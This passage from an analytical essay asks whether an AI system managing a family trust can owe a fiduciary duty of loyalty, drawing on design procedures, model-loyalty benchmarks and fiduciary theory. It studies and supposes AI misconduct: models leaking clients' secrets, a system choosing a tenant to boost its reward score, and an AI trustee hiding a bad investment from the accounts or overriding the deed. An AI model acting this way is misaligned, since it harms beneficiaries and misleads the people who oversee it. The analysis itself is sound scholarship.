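Such a fund could replace a trustee's personal wealth as a source of compensation. An insurer could also do some of what Lo wants by charging more for a system that had failed its tests, or by refusing to cover it. But compensating the daughter for her loss would not take away anyone else's gain. If the deployer had received a commission for arranging the loan to the restaurant, the insurer could pay her the £80,000 and the deployer could still keep the commission. The law would also need to make the deployer hand it over. Someone would also have to tell the daughter about the loan, because under a secret trust she might not know about it and so might never make a claim, whereas the victim of a car accident knows that it has happened.

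## Designing loyalty into the system

An insurance fund can compensate the daughter only after she has lost money. She would need it less if a designer could build an AI trustee that was unable to favour anyone else. On this view, the right architecture (the system's objectives, permissions and payment access) could satisfy the duty of loyalty before the system decides anything.

Benthall and Shekman (2023) set out a procedure for trying to design loyalty into a system in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*. They call a system "Fiduciary AI" if it upholds the duties that its operator owes, so the operator remains the fiduciary. The procedure has six groups of questions, which a designer can ask while building a system or an auditor can ask about a finished one.

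### Six steps for one family trust

Suppose a bank is trustee of the shop and the £200,000 and wants an AI system to make its decisions. The father's deed also gives everything to a children's hospice if his daughter dies before she is 25.

The designer begins with the context, which includes the purpose of the arrangement, the roles people play in it and the rules they must follow. The purpose here is to pay for the daughter's upbringing and hand over the property when she is 25. The rules include the deed, the duty to keep accounts and the ban on mixing trust property with the bank's own. Benthall and Shekman point out that nobody is a fiduciary for all purposes, and they want a system to do nothing outside its role. A system that manages the shop should therefore be unable to offer the daughter one of the bank's credit cards.

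The designer then identifies the principals, the people whose interests the system must serve. They are the daughter and the hospice, not the bank that pays for the system or the employee who types the requests. Benthall and Shekman give the example of a medical system that serves its patients' best interests but obeys its operators through a separate interface. The bank's employee could likewise order the system to print the accounts, but not to rent the shop cheaply to one of the bank's customers.

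Assessing the daughter's best interests is harder. A designer can measure people's well-being, ask them to compare options, or infer their values from their behaviour. But the same behaviour can fit many sets of values, and people often want a fiduciary because they cannot judge their own interests. Both problems arise with a nine-year-old. Benthall and Shekman also advise against letting a system keep learning people's interests while it works, because it could influence what it learns. It might, for example, ask the daughter only questions that produce convenient answers.

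The law supplies part of the answer. The prudent investor rule requires American trustees to seek a good return for an acceptable risk, but it does not settle whether to pay for music lessons. For choices that play out over many years, Benthall and Shekman use a standard equation:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + β × E(V(s′))]

Here s is the trust's present situation, a is an action the trustee could take, and r is the immediate benefit to the daughter. E(V(s′)) is the value the trustee can expect from next year's situation onwards. As in the widow's trust, β is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later benefits, and a higher β discounts them less.

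Suppose music lessons would be worth 6 to the daughter today, while the same money would be worth 10 when she is 25. If β is 0.95, the later benefit counts as 4.4 (10 × 0.95¹⁶) and the system pays for the lessons. If β is 0.99, it counts as 8.5 and the system saves the money. Neither value of β is obviously wrong, and she cannot say which choice she would prefer at 25.

Next, the designer combines the principals' interests. Every pound spent on the daughter's schooling reduces what the hospice might receive. The duty of impartiality does not require equal treatment, as *Nestle* showed. Benthall and Shekman advise the designer to be guided by the purpose of the relationship. The father's purpose suggests putting his daughter first, but if the program ranks her interests strictly above the hospice's, it will spend £50,000 on a pony she barely wants. A weighted formula avoids this, but somebody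 has to choose the weight, as with the widow and her son. Benthall and Shekman accept that the choice has ethical consequences.

The designer builds in loyalty by giving the system this combined objective and adding specific rules. Kolt lists several from American agency law: an agent may not profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else. The rules matter because every objective leaves something out. An objective that counted rent but ignored the condition of the building would lead the system to put off mending the roof. Benthall and Shekman cite a mathematical result that an incomplete objective can lead to losses of any size.

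The last step is care, which includes checking what the system assumes when it has little information. Suppose it must estimate how likely the baker is to stop paying rent. Accounts like his are 1.1 times as common among tenants who default as among those who don't, so the system multiplies its starting odds of default by 1.1. A starting estimate of 10% becomes 11%, and one of 30% becomes 32%. The starting estimate almost decides whether the baker keeps his lease, and a programmer may have left it at a preset value.

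An auditor can put the same questions to the bank later and compare its written answers with what the system does. This is the procedure's main benefit, because it reveals choices such as β that people might otherwise miss. Benthall and Shekman call the procedure "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for compliance, since judges interpret loyalty after the event and a business may misuse a well-designed system. Legislators could change this by creating a safe harbour, a defined minimum that counts as compliance. This would protect the bank from liability, but it would protect the daughter only if the minimum were high enough.

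### Knowing the rule and following it

In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) hoped that a designer could avoid spelling out so much. He imagined a client who tells an AI adviser to make her rich by retirement and ends up with investments she cannot sell. If she had added "serve as a fiduciary to me", he argued, the adviser could have used court opinions about fiduciaries to fill the gaps in her instructions.

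Nay tested whether language models had enough legal knowledge for this. He started with more than 18,000 American court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed the subject most. A language model, text-davinci-003, divided each opinion into steps that described a situation, what someone did and whether the court's view of the action was positive, negative or uncertain. In one step, which the model labelled negative, a bank added six of its own expensive, poorly performing funds to its employees' pension plan. After Nay removed opinions that the model rated unhelpful, just over 500 remained, with a median of seven steps.

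He then hid the court's view and asked three OpenAI models to predict it, scoring only the steps labelled positive or negative. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%. Curie, a small model from 2020, scored 27%, though it could also answer "unsure", which always counted as wrong. Text-davinci-002 scored 73% and text-davinci-003 scored 78%.

The best score is hard to interpret because text-davinci-003 had written the labels it was predicting, and paralegals had not finished checking them. Some steps in Nay's example begin with "Plaintiffs allege", so a negative label may reflect an accusation rather than a court's finding. The experiment measured only whether a model could recognise disloyalty in someone else, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

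Researchers have since tested how models behave when they represent someone. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, wrote 10,298 examples in which a model had to keep a client's secrets from an opponent or ignore misleading information. They measured leakage like this:

L = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each secret has a weight w from 1 to 3 for how much harm its disclosure would do, and a score s from 0 to 1 for how much of it the opponent could work out. Suppose the trust's AI is negotiating with the baker and has three secrets, which are its lowest acceptable rent (weight 3), the lack of any other tenant (3) and the date when school fees are due (2). If it hints at the rent (score 0.33), reveals the date (1) and gives away nothing about other tenants (0), L is (3 × 0.33 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0)/8, or 37%.

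The table gives average leakage and the share of correct decisions when someone supplied misleading information. The "prompted" columns are for models that Huang and colleagues told to reason about loyalty. They trained only the three smaller models.

| Model | Leakage | Leakage, prompted | Leakage, trained | Correct | Correct, prompted | Correct, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 12% | – | 88% | 87% | – |
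| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 16% | – | 84% | 83% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 19% | 6% | 59% | 64% | 71% |
| Marin-8B | 57% | 57% | 13% | 52% | 54% | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 54% | 19% | 54% | 73% | 66% |

Telling models to be loyal helped some a great deal and others hardly at all, which counts against Nay's hope that one phrase would be enough. Training worked better. It used a reward of U − 0.5 × L, where U measures progress on the client's task and L measures the secrets revealed. Including U meant that models could not succeed by refusing to talk. The 0.5 weight is also a designer's choice, and under it a reply that completes the task but reveals every secret scores higher (0.5) than one that reveals nothing but makes little progress (0.33).

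General ability did not substitute for this training. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics, it got better at mathematics but worse at both loyalty tasks. The low leakage figures somewhat overstate the trained models' improvement, because the models were tested against the same opponent they had trained against. Against a different opponent, Llama kept 82.5% of its improvement. Because all the pressure came from outsiders, the experiment does not show whether the same training would stop a model from favouring its provider.

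In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 downloadable models in negotiations over refunds, bills and sales. Each model had a limit it could not exceed and had to ask its client before accepting some offers. The models reached 13,755 agreements, and 48% of them involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The best model got the right outcome without a breach in 75% of negotiations and the worst in 6%. A simple rule-based program did so in 92%, although Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios worked. He did not test the leading commercial models, and he switched off or limited the models' reasoning.

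Liu also tried three remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of fiduciary duties made no significant difference. Longer loyalty instructions, taken from Bojie Li and Noah Shi's *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. The third remedy was a separate program that checked each binding step before it took effect. It stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements, but the model revealed as many secrets as before because the program did not read its messages.

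### What each design measure leaves open

A limit outside the model, such as Liu's checking program, has the advantage that the model cannot override or forget it. But such a limit covers only what someone designed it to cover, and the same is true of other measures that a designer could build into the daughter's trust.

| Design measure | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system cannot pay the provider, the deployer or their affiliates | Buying the bank's own funds or services | Buying from an outsider who pays the bank a commission |
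| The objective leaves out the provider's revenue | Openly trading the daughter's return against the provider's fees | A setting that raises revenue without mentioning it |
| Each trust has a separate memory | Using one family's secrets in another family's trust | Errors that every copy of the model shares |
| The beneficiary can read the deployer's instructions | A secret order to favour a particular seller | Preferences from training that appear in no instruction |
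| The system logs its reasons | A decision with no explanation to check | True reasons that do not justify the decision |
| An outside auditor can rerun the system | A firm hiding its own unfavourable tests | Changes made after the audit |
| The beneficiary must consent to updates | A change that nobody told her about | Consent from someone who is too young or does not understand |

A separate program could enforce the ban on payments by comparing every payee with a list of the provider's and deployer's affiliates and refusing any match. Someone would have to keep the list up to date. If the provider bought a roofing company, the system could hire that company until someone added it to the list.

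Boine (2023) argues in *Fiduciary Principles in AI* that a digital therapist should not recommend a paid meditation app from the same company. A ban on payments by the therapist would not prevent this, because the patient buys the app. The designer would also have to restrict what the system may recommend, which is harder because advice can favour a product without naming it. Excluding revenue from the objective leaves a similar gap, as the robo-adviser's minimum cash share showed. The SEC's abandoned proposal might have closed that gap.

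*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) treats secret orders as a danger to loyalty, and disclosing the deployer's instructions would expose them. But the daughter could only read the instructions, not change them, and an instruction such as "prefer established funds" may look harmless if she does not know that the bank owns most of the funds on the list.

A log of an AI trustee's reasons can be accurate without showing whether its choice was justified. Huang and colleagues scored whether evidence supported each reason a model gave, and training raised the scores to between 91% and 99%. Part of the improvement came from models giving fewer reasons. The researchers also scored each reason separately and did not assess whether the reasons together justified the choice. An AI trustee could accurately record that a builder was local and available in May but omit that he cost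 twice as much as his competitor. An auditor would need the rejected quotes as well as the log.

Consent to updates would protect an adult who had good advice and could refuse. Benthall and Shekman hold that a principal's consent alone does not fulfil a fiduciary's duty, partly because a system's design can influence what people agree to. If the bank consented on behalf of the nine-year-old, it would be approving its own changes.

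These measures work better together. An auditor can use the logs, and disclosed instructions make it easier to notice a setting that favours the bank. But each measure needs someone to maintain it, and the bank or the provider could weaken any of them in the next update.

### The power to change the design

Suppose the bank charges a percentage of the trust's assets, and a manager raises β from 0.95 to 0.99 in a routine update. The system stops paying for the music lessons, the money stays in the trust and the bank's fees rise. The system has paid the bank only what the deed allows, and its objective still leaves out revenue. The manager can also defend the change, because Benthall and Shekman cite an argument that a fiduciary should sometimes be more patient than the person it serves.

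The manager has made a decision about the daughter's upbringing without reading her file. Her aunt would have used discretion each time a teacher's bill arrived, but the manager used it once, for all the children whose trusts run on the system. The architecture has therefore moved some of the trustee's discretion to the people who design and maintain the system. If loyalty means using discretion for the beneficiary, a system that someone else can still rewrite cannot satisfy the duty in advance.

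Not everyone who designs something is a fiduciary. A locksmith who makes a safe has no power over the money inside once the owner has changed the combination. A programmer who sells a finished system and cannot change it afterward is in a similar position, though a bad default can still do harm for years. A provider that can change the system every night has much more power over the trust.

Boine describes how users of Replika, a virtual companion, formed romantic relationships with it and trusted that it would always be there. The company then suddenly ended all of these relationships. She calls this a demonstration of "unilateral power". The company may have had good reasons, but the users had no say. Boine also expects judges looking for disloyal intent to examine what purpose a company designed its AI to serve. If they do, they will need to know what the design was on the day of the decision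 and who had changed it.

Refusing all updates would not solve the problem. The trust lasts sixteen years, during which tax law will change and someone may find a way to trick the system into paying a false invoice. Deciding not to repair it would also affect the daughter.

A better answer is to divide the power. The bank could publish a specification listing the objective, the value of β, the payment limits and the standing instructions. It could also record a digital fingerprint of the version in use, a short code calculated from the system's files that changes if anyone alters them. The payment program would accept decisions only from the version with that fingerprint. An independent controller, who earned nothing from the bank's or the provider's sales, would have to approve any new version. The controller could first run past decisions through both versions and ask why the music lessons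 had disappeared.

The lock works only if someone other than the provider holds the files. Many commercial models run on the provider's own computers, and Huang and colleagues warn that updates to such models, or their withdrawal, may prevent others from reproducing the study's scores exactly. A bank can keep its own copy of a downloadable model, but those Liu tested were often disloyal. Huang and colleagues' results make this tradeoff between control and loyalty less stark, because their small, downloadable version of Llama leaked less than GPT-5.5 after training, though it made more mistakes when someone gave it misleading information.

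If an independent review of an update costs £40,000, a trust with £200,000 cannot pay for it alone. If 10,000 trusts share the cost, each pays £4, but they all depend on the same controller, and a mistake in one review affects every family. The controller would also need to let the provider stop payments immediately in an emergency, even though this could leave the daughter's school fees unpaid.

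With these arrangements, the bank's manager could no longer raise β alone or hide the change, and the person who approved it would not profit from higher fees. That would be an improvement on the Schwab robo-adviser. When the daughter was older, she could also compare the system's decisions with the specification. Those decisions could still be wrong for her, because a published β may suit other children better.

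The arrangements also give discretion to the controller, who, like the protector in Reyes's proposal, could have interests of their own. If the bank chose the controller and could decline to renew the contract, the controller would have a career to protect.

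## Is the duty empty, satisfied, or still owed?

Suppose the bank found a controller with no career to protect, and the design then worked perfectly. An AI trustee manages the shop and the £200,000 for the nine-year-old daughter. Neither it nor anyone behind it can gain from the trust, and it always chooses what it judges best for her.

The baker's lease runs out. He offers £18,000 a year to renew it, and a woman who wants to open a café offers £21,000. The system estimates a 30% chance that the café will fail during the year, which would halve the rent the shop earns. That makes the café's offer worth £17,850 (£21,000 − 0.3 × £10,500), so the system renews the baker's lease.

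There are three possible readings of whether the system has performed a trustee's duty of loyalty. On the "empty" reading, it never had the duty, just as the lock on a shop door has no duty not to steal. On the "satisfied" reading, it owes the duty and never breaches it, like an aunt who holds her niece's money in trust and has never wanted any of it. On the "merely matching" reading, it does what a loyal trustee would do, but it isn't loyal.

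Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so even a child can buy from him safely, but who does this because honesty is good for business. He acts in conformity with his duty but not from duty. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz drew a similar distinction between conforming to a requirement, which means doing what is required, and complying with it, which means doing so because it is required.

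The choice between these readings matters when something is about to go wrong. Suppose the café owner secretly pays the provider to write an update that would favour her, and someone discovers the deal before the provider installs the update. On the satisfied reading, the system already owes the daughter loyalty, so she could ask a court to enforce that duty before she loses any rent. On the empty reading, she has no claim against the system and needs to find a person who owes her a duty. On the merely matching reading, she might have had a complaint even while the system was choosing well, if courts consider a trustee's reasons.

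The Australian judge Owens (2026) describes a debate about whether people owe fiduciary duties because they are fiduciaries, or are fiduciaries because they owe the duties. On the first view, an AI system might seem to owe loyalty simply because it does a trustee's job. On the second, someone must show that the system can owe a duty at all, and under current law it cannot, because it is not a legal person. The duty would then be empty because the system lacks legal status, not because it lacks self-interest, and a legislature could grant that status. Whether the lack of self-interest would still make the duty pointless depends on the duty's purpose.

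### Loyalty as protection against temptation

In *Fiduciary Loyalty: Protecting the Due Performance of Non-Fiduciary Duties* (2010), Matthew Conaglen argues that the no-conflict and no-profit rules keep a trustee away from temptations that could lead to performing other duties badly. Those non-fiduciary duties, such as getting a proper rent for the shop, are the ones that matter most to the daughter. Andrew Gold, in *Pernicious Loyalty*, describes Conaglen's account as purely proscriptive, meaning that loyalty consists only of things a fiduciary must not do. Conaglen takes a similar approach to company directors in *Interaction between statutory and general law duties concerning company director conflicts* (2013), where he argues that the way their different duties interact helps to explain the purpose of the conflict rules.

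On this theory, the rules against self-interest still apply to the AI trustee, but they prevent nothing it would otherwise have done. The system complies with them, insofar as it can comply with anything. The duties these rules protect matter as much as before, because the daughter still needs the rent. The rule against conflicting duties also still serves a purpose, because the system could not bargain properly for both the niece's trust and the nephew's.

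The rules serve a purpose whenever temptation is possible. In a passage Langbein quotes, an Ohio court explained in 1875 that courts cancel transactions affected by a conflict "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud". To judge whether there may be fraud, the father's family needs to know both the system's current goals and who can change the system later.

Robert Sitkoff's *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law* (2004) starts from the economic concept of agency costs, which are the costs of relying on someone whose interests differ from one's own. They include the money spent on monitoring that person, the money the person spends on proving reliable, and the losses that occur anyway. Galoob and Leib explain in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* (2018) that economists of this school justify fiduciary duties as a way to deter misconduct, through the threat of liability, when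 clients cannot supervise an agent closely.

Suppose the aunt could make £5,000 by letting the shop cheaply to a company she secretly owned. If a court catches her, she must return the money and bear a further cost, such as legal fees or the loss of her job. Her expected gain is:

(1 − q) × G − q × S

G is the profit, q is the chance that someone finds out, and S is the further cost. If q is 40% and S is zero, she can expect to gain £3,000, so an order to hand back the profit would not deter her by itself. The scheme stops being worthwhile only if S is more than £7,500.

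For the AI trustee, G and S are both zero because it can neither gain nor lose anything, so no penalty can deter it. But if someone at the provider could secretly earn £20 a year from each of 10,000 trusts by changing the system, G would be £200,000 for that person, and S would have to exceed £300,000 to deter them. Under the agency-cost theory, the duty therefore has no effect on the system itself but is still useful for deterring anyone who could profit from altering it.

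Galoob and Leib write that economists fill gaps in the duty by asking what the two sides would have agreed to if they had bargained in advance. The father would have paid for a promise from the bank and the provider not to change the software for their own benefit, but hardly for a promise that the software would not enrich itself.

Irit Samet (2008) defends the strict rule on different grounds. She thinks conflicts of interest are dangerous even for virtuous, professional fiduciaries, because people deceive themselves. A trustee with something to gain can come to see a harmful transaction as harmless. The role makes this more likely because fiduciaries have wide discretion in applying their duty and much more power than the person who depends on them. Samet concludes that the law should stop fiduciaries from even considering whether a particular conflict is acceptable, because self-deception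 can corrupt their reasoning.

An AI trustee that "always chooses what it judges best" could still have a bias it cannot detect. An aunt who has talked herself into letting the shop to her employer may also be choosing what she judges best for her niece, but her sincerity does not help, because her interest has already distorted her judgment. A system that cannot gain has no profit to deceive itself about, but if it chose the baker because a chatbot had written his letter, it would still report that it had chosen the best tenant.

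The strict rule would not prevent this, because neither the system nor anyone behind it has a gain to surrender. Samet's explanation applies more directly to the bank's managers. A manager who changes how patient the system is for 10,000 children has wide discretion and great power over them. If more patience brings higher fees, that manager has a motive to believe that patience is good for children. Samet's argument therefore supports keeping even honest people with a stake in the fees away from such settings.

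### Loyalty as a matter of reasons

Lionel Smith, in *Prescriptive Fiduciary Duties*, rejects the view, which he regards as dominant in Australia, that fiduciary duties only forbid things. He says the disagreement goes beyond terminology because it comes from the nature of fiduciary relationships and the justification for the duties. In his theory, loyalty governs the reasons for which a fiduciary uses power. A trustee must decide according to what he believes is best for the beneficiary, and a court can set aside a decision made for the wrong reason.

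The English case *Item Software (UK) Ltd v Fassihi* (2004) shows why someone might care about a fiduciary's reasons. As Galoob and Leib recount it, Item sold software made by Isograph. When the contract came up for renegotiation, Fassihi, one of Item's directors, gave his colleague the plausible advice to drive a hard bargain. But he had secretly offered to sell Isograph's software through his own company, and he was urging Isograph to drop Item. The talks failed and Isograph ended the contract. The court held Fassihi liable for hiding his plan, not for his advice. A loyal director could have given the same advice without doing anything wrong.

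On Smith's theory, having no self-interest is not enough to make the AI trustee loyal. If the system had let the baker's lease run out and done nothing, it would have had no bad motive, but it would have failed to use its power for the daughter. It might be loyal because it compares the offers in order to choose the better one for her. If comparing them for that purpose counts as acting for a reason, the system satisfies the duty. If only a conscious being can act for a reason, the system's conduct matches what the duty requires without satisfying it, however good the lease turns out to be.

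Galoob and Leib argue that a fiduciary can be disloyal while behaving exactly as a loyal person would. In their account, loyalty also requires deliberation, conscientiousness and robustness. Deliberation is how a fiduciary thinks about what to do. Conscientiousness is the right connection between that thinking and the action. Robustness means that the commitment would survive at least some changes in circumstances.

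One of their examples is a Delaware case about Nine Systems, a young media company. In 2002, the directors approved a refinancing that reduced some shareholders' stake from 26% to 2%. They valued the company at $4 million, using a rough calculation with handwritten notes. The court later found that the company had been worth almost nothing, so the price was not unfair. It still held that the directors had breached their duties, because their process was unfair. For example, they held meetings on the Sabbath and other Jewish holidays, when they knew that the only independent director could not attend.

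Galoob and Leib read the case as proof that deliberation matters in itself, but the case also involved conduct. The controlling shareholders had increased their own stake, and a director had been excluded. Galoob and Leib take a clearer example from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. An agent who is free to choose breaches the duty of good faith by flipping a coin, even if the same choice would have been proper after an honest attempt to make an informed decision. If the AI trustee had picked the baker with a random number, the daughter would have the same tenant and the same rent, but it would be hard to call the decision loyal.

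A tester could check whether the system does better than a coin. Galoob and Leib compare an insensitive fiduciary to a clock that has stopped at eight. The clock is right twice a day, but nobody can learn the time from it because it always shows eight. The tester could give the AI trustee the same two offers with new facts, for example that the shop's roof will collapse unless it is repaired within two months and that the café owner will pay three years' rent in advance. If the system still chooses the baker and cannot explain how the choice serves the daughter's interests, it is like the stopped clock. If its choices change as her needs change, it passes an important part of the test.

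The theory does not require the system to love her, either. In *Commonwealth v. Washington*, a man sentenced to death for murder claimed that his trial lawyer had hated him. The court replied that the constitutional right to a lawyer does not govern how lawyers and clients feel about each other. Hatred would matter only if the lawyer had acted on it and sabotaged the defence. If a lawyer can be loyal to a client he hates, a system is not disloyal merely because it feels nothing.

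The hardest requirement for an AI trustee concerns why the daughter's interests count. Criddle and Fox-Decent, who dispute the theory in an argument about government, describe it as requiring a fiduciary to give "nonderivative significance" to another person's interests. Her interests must matter to the trustee because they are hers, not because serving them achieves something else. A sceptic could say that they matter to the AI only because its developers rewarded it for helping people. But a bank employee who looks after trusts for a salary can also be loyal, so the origin of a commitment cannot by itself show whether a trustee meets the requirement.

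A more useful question is what the system does when the daughter's interests conflict with its reward. Suppose the bank scores the system on this year's rent, and the café would not fail until next year. If the system chooses the café to improve its score, it was treating her interests only as a means to scoring well. If it chooses the baker and accepts the lower score, it was treating her interests as important in themselves, at least in the functional sense that a tester can observe. The imagined system passes this test because it always chooses what it judges best for her, but a real system would need to be tested.

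Leib and Galoob's theory rules out a loyal AI only if deliberation requires a conscious mind. They also argue that fiduciary norms do not fit international law, because compliance there depends on how states behave, not on why they do it. If deliberation does require a conscious mind, and people could judge an AI trustee only by its behaviour, the same reasoning suggests that fiduciary law would not apply to it at all. The view that the AI's conduct merely matches the duty would then become the view that the duty is empty, because there would be no point in imposing a duty on something that could only imitate compliance.

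Writing about robo-advisers in 2018, Galoob and Leib thought that an algorithm programmed to favour a firm's own inferior products would seem to violate loyalty, and that the betrayal would come from the people who designed, marketed or used it. They were less sure about "black-box" systems, whose workings neither customers nor programmers can follow. To them, those systems did not seem to invite betrayal in the same way, so their theory gave no clear extra reason to apply fiduciary duties, although other considerations might provide one.

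They underestimate what people can do with a system without fully understanding it. Schwab could have set its cash minimum even if no one understood how the rest of its program chose investments. Whoever deploys a language model can tell it to recommend sponsored flights without knowing how it produces a sentence. Opacity makes such betrayal harder to detect, which is a reason to impose stricter duties on the people involved.

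The robustness requirement applies to those people too. Many courts stop a lawyer from dropping a small client to sue that client on behalf of a more profitable one, even where the professional rules seem to allow it. If the provider withdrew the daughter's AI trustee because other customers would pay more for the same computers, the provider, rather than the system, would have abandoned her.

Samet (2024) makes conscience the foundation of trust law, arguing that every claim against a trustee invokes a demand about conscience. A system without a conscience could at most behave as conscience demands, which gives Brown's objection some theoretical support. But courts already enforce trusts against banks, which have no conscience in the ordinary sense. They hold a bank to the standard a conscientious trustee would meet, and the same standard could apply to decisions the bank makes through an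 AI system.

The merely matching reading therefore matters more to moral philosophers than to judges. Galoob and Leib accept that courts rarely enforce the inner side of loyalty. One reason they give is that enforcing it too strictly would defeat its purpose, because a trustee who acts only from fear of a lawsuit is already acting for the wrong reason. If a court found the baker's lease prudent, within the deed and free of any outside payment, it would be unlikely to cancel the lease just because the trustee had no inner life.

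### Loyalty that does harm

Gold points out that loyalty can harm the beneficiary, other people or society, even when a fiduciary acts in good faith. This complicates the argument so far, which has treated perfect loyalty as something to hope for. He calls the harmful cases "pernicious loyalty" when the same kind of loyalty is usually valuable. They happen because loyalty is tenacious, meaning that a loyal person keeps to it across many circumstances, including some in which it does damage.

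One of his examples comes from the legal scholar David Luban. The lawyer for one company in a merger drafted the contract and made a mistake that gave the other side a huge advantage. The mistake was unlikely to be discovered for a long time, if ever. Suppose the other side's lawyer notices it and advises his client to point it out, but the client refuses. Luban argues that a lawyer who takes a fiduciary view of his job must then either resign or keep quiet.

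The AI trustee could face the same choice. Suppose the baker's solicitor drafts the new lease and mistakenly types an annual rent increase of 8% instead of the agreed 3%. After five years the baker would pay £26,448 a year instead of £20,867. A court might correct the lease if the baker could prove that the trustee had noticed the mistake, but he might never find out that it had. A system that always chose what was best for the daughter might decide to stay silent.

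A human trustee would probably tell the baker, and nobody would sue her for it. Gold calls this leeway "agency slack". Fiduciaries can sometimes be less than fully devoted to their beneficiaries because the law overlooks it or declines to enforce the duty. An AI trustee that never departs from its objective has no slack unless a designer provides it.

Gold considers two other ways to limit harmful loyalty. Fiduciaries could police themselves with what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls a "standby strategy", normally acting out of loyalty without further thought but stopping to reflect when they notice a warning sign. The law could also prohibit particular kinds of conduct. A designer could adopt both by making the system refer doubtful cases to a person and forbidding it to exploit an obvious drafting error.

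Each solution has a drawback. Gold worries that fiduciaries who may decide when to be less loyal will use that freedom for themselves. The AI trustee would not, but whoever decides when it should be less loyal could. For example, a bank might tell the system to treat withdrawals from the bank as harmful to financial stability, and so put its own interest ahead of the daughter's. Gold tentatively favours narrow exceptions and accepts that they will not prevent all harmful loyalty. That seems right for an AI trustee, because people can publish and test a narrow exception more easily than a general instruction to be reasonable.

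### The honest person and the holy will

People who have no wish to steal are still bound by the law of theft, and nobody would suggest exempting them. One reason is that they could change their minds. Another is that the law protects ownership, and the baker owns his ovens whether or not his neighbours want them. In the same way, the daughter has a right to have her property used for her own benefit, whether or not her trustee is tempted to misuse it.

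This comparison defeats the simplest argument that the duty is empty, which is that a trustee with no self-interest has no duty of loyalty. If that argument worked, a perfectly honest aunt would have no duty either. However, the comparison does not prove that the AI trustee has a duty. An honest person can understand the law of theft, be held responsible for breaking it, and own things that a court can take. A system without legal status can at most understand the law.

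Kant's idea of a holy will seems to suit the AI trustee better. In the *Groundwork*, he explains that moral commands tell imperfect beings what they ought to do, since such beings don't always want to do what is right. Kant says "ought" is out of place for a holy will, such as God's, because it necessarily wills what the moral law requires. The law still describes what such a will does but doesn't need to constrain it.

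It would make no sense to say that a being with what Kant calls a holy will ought to be loyal, but the AI trustee differs from such a being in three ways. A holy will needs no independent controller because it cannot turn bad, whereas a provider could change the trustee overnight. A holy will's goodness comes from its own reason, while the trustee's objective comes from people who could have chosen another. Finally, the trustee can be wrong about what is best, even though it always does what it judges best. For example, its estimate that the café had a 30% chance of failing may be poor.

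Perhaps someone could fix the system in a chip that nobody could alter. Like a holy will, it could not then turn disloyal, but it could still make mistakes. The reason for not telling it what it ought to do would also be different, and would be the same as for a lock. People don't tell a lock that it ought to stay closed, because the person to speak to is whoever chose the lock and can replace it.

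Neither comparison fits an AI trustee well. The honest person can owe a duty without being tempted to breach it, but the law can address her, unlike the AI. The holy will needs no commands, but its goodness depends on no one else, whereas the AI's good behaviour depends on people deciding to install it, keep it running and leave it unchanged. Those people have money and careers at stake, so they are imperfect in Kant's sense and "ought" applies to them.

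Under present law, the duty of loyalty is empty for the AI system, which cannot owe anything, but the bank still owes that duty to the daughter. The bank satisfies it only while it keeps its own interests out of how it chooses and controls the system. If a legislature made the system a legal person, it would be plausible that the system satisfied the duty not to self-deal, but that would not mean it had done everything a trustee must do.

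### The duties that remain

None of the theories removes a trustee's other duties. For Conaglen, the loyalty rules exist to protect those duties. The agency-cost theory relies on the duty of care to control poor work, which can be expensive even when nobody is dishonest. Samet's argument about self-deception concerns conflicts of interest and gives no reason to relax the other duties. On Smith's theory, good motives cannot excuse carelessness, because the standard of care is objective. Galoob and Leib accept that wrongful behaviour is enough for liability, whatever the fiduciary was thinking. An AI trustee that wants nothing for itself could therefore fail in at least six ways.

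| Duty | How the AI trustee could fail | Who could bear the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Care | It estimates the café's chance of failure without reading the owner's accounts | The legal trustee, and the provider if a contract or statute says so |
| Impartiality | It spends so freely on the daughter that it ignores the hospice that would inherit if she died | The legal trustee |
| Obedience to the terms | It keeps the property until she is 30 because it thinks 25 is too young | The legal trustee |
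| Proper purpose | It uses a power to pay for her schooling to separate her from a friend it dislikes for her | The legal trustee, and any protector or director who uses such a power |
| Confidentiality | It tells a school how much she will inherit, hoping to get her a place | The legal trustee, and the provider or deployer that receives the information |
| Accounting | It leaves a bad investment out of the accounts so that she will not worry | The legal trustee |

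Five of these failures come from trying to benefit or protect her. The duty of proper purpose, which may be the least familiar, requires a trustee to use each power only for the purpose the settlor intended, even if the trustee has a kind motive for using it otherwise. The father gave his trustee power to pay for an education, so the trustee may not use that power to choose his daughter's friends.

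Gold would treat some of these failures as disloyalty too. He thinks an agent crosses a limit set by loyalty itself when she pursues her principal's best interests so paternalistically that she ignores what the principal is known to want. The imagined system therefore follows the wrong rule when it chooses whatever it judges best for the daughter. A trustee should choose the best option the deed allows, using each power for the purposes for which her father gave it. When a decision affects the hospice, the trustee must also consider the hospice.

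The lease most directly tests the duty of care. If a careful reader of the café owner's accounts would have put the chance of failure at 20%, her offer was worth £18,900 and the system's choice cost the trust an expected £900 in the first year. Nobody made a profit that a court could take away, so the daughter needs compensation from someone who owed her care and has the money to pay.

That is normally the legal trustee, here the bank. It may let the system do the calculation, but it remains answerable for the result of relying on it. The system misjudged one café, but the bank's mistake would be failing to check how the system estimated the risk of any new business, which could affect every shop in every trust the bank manages. A court would probably ask what tests the bank had run and what it had done about the failures it found.

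The bank could not escape its duty by persuading the father to name the software as trustee. English courts do not let a trust fail because it has no trustee. If the father's will had named a system that could not own the shop, his executors would have held it for his daughter, and owed her the duties that the software could not owe, until someone appointed a proper trustee.

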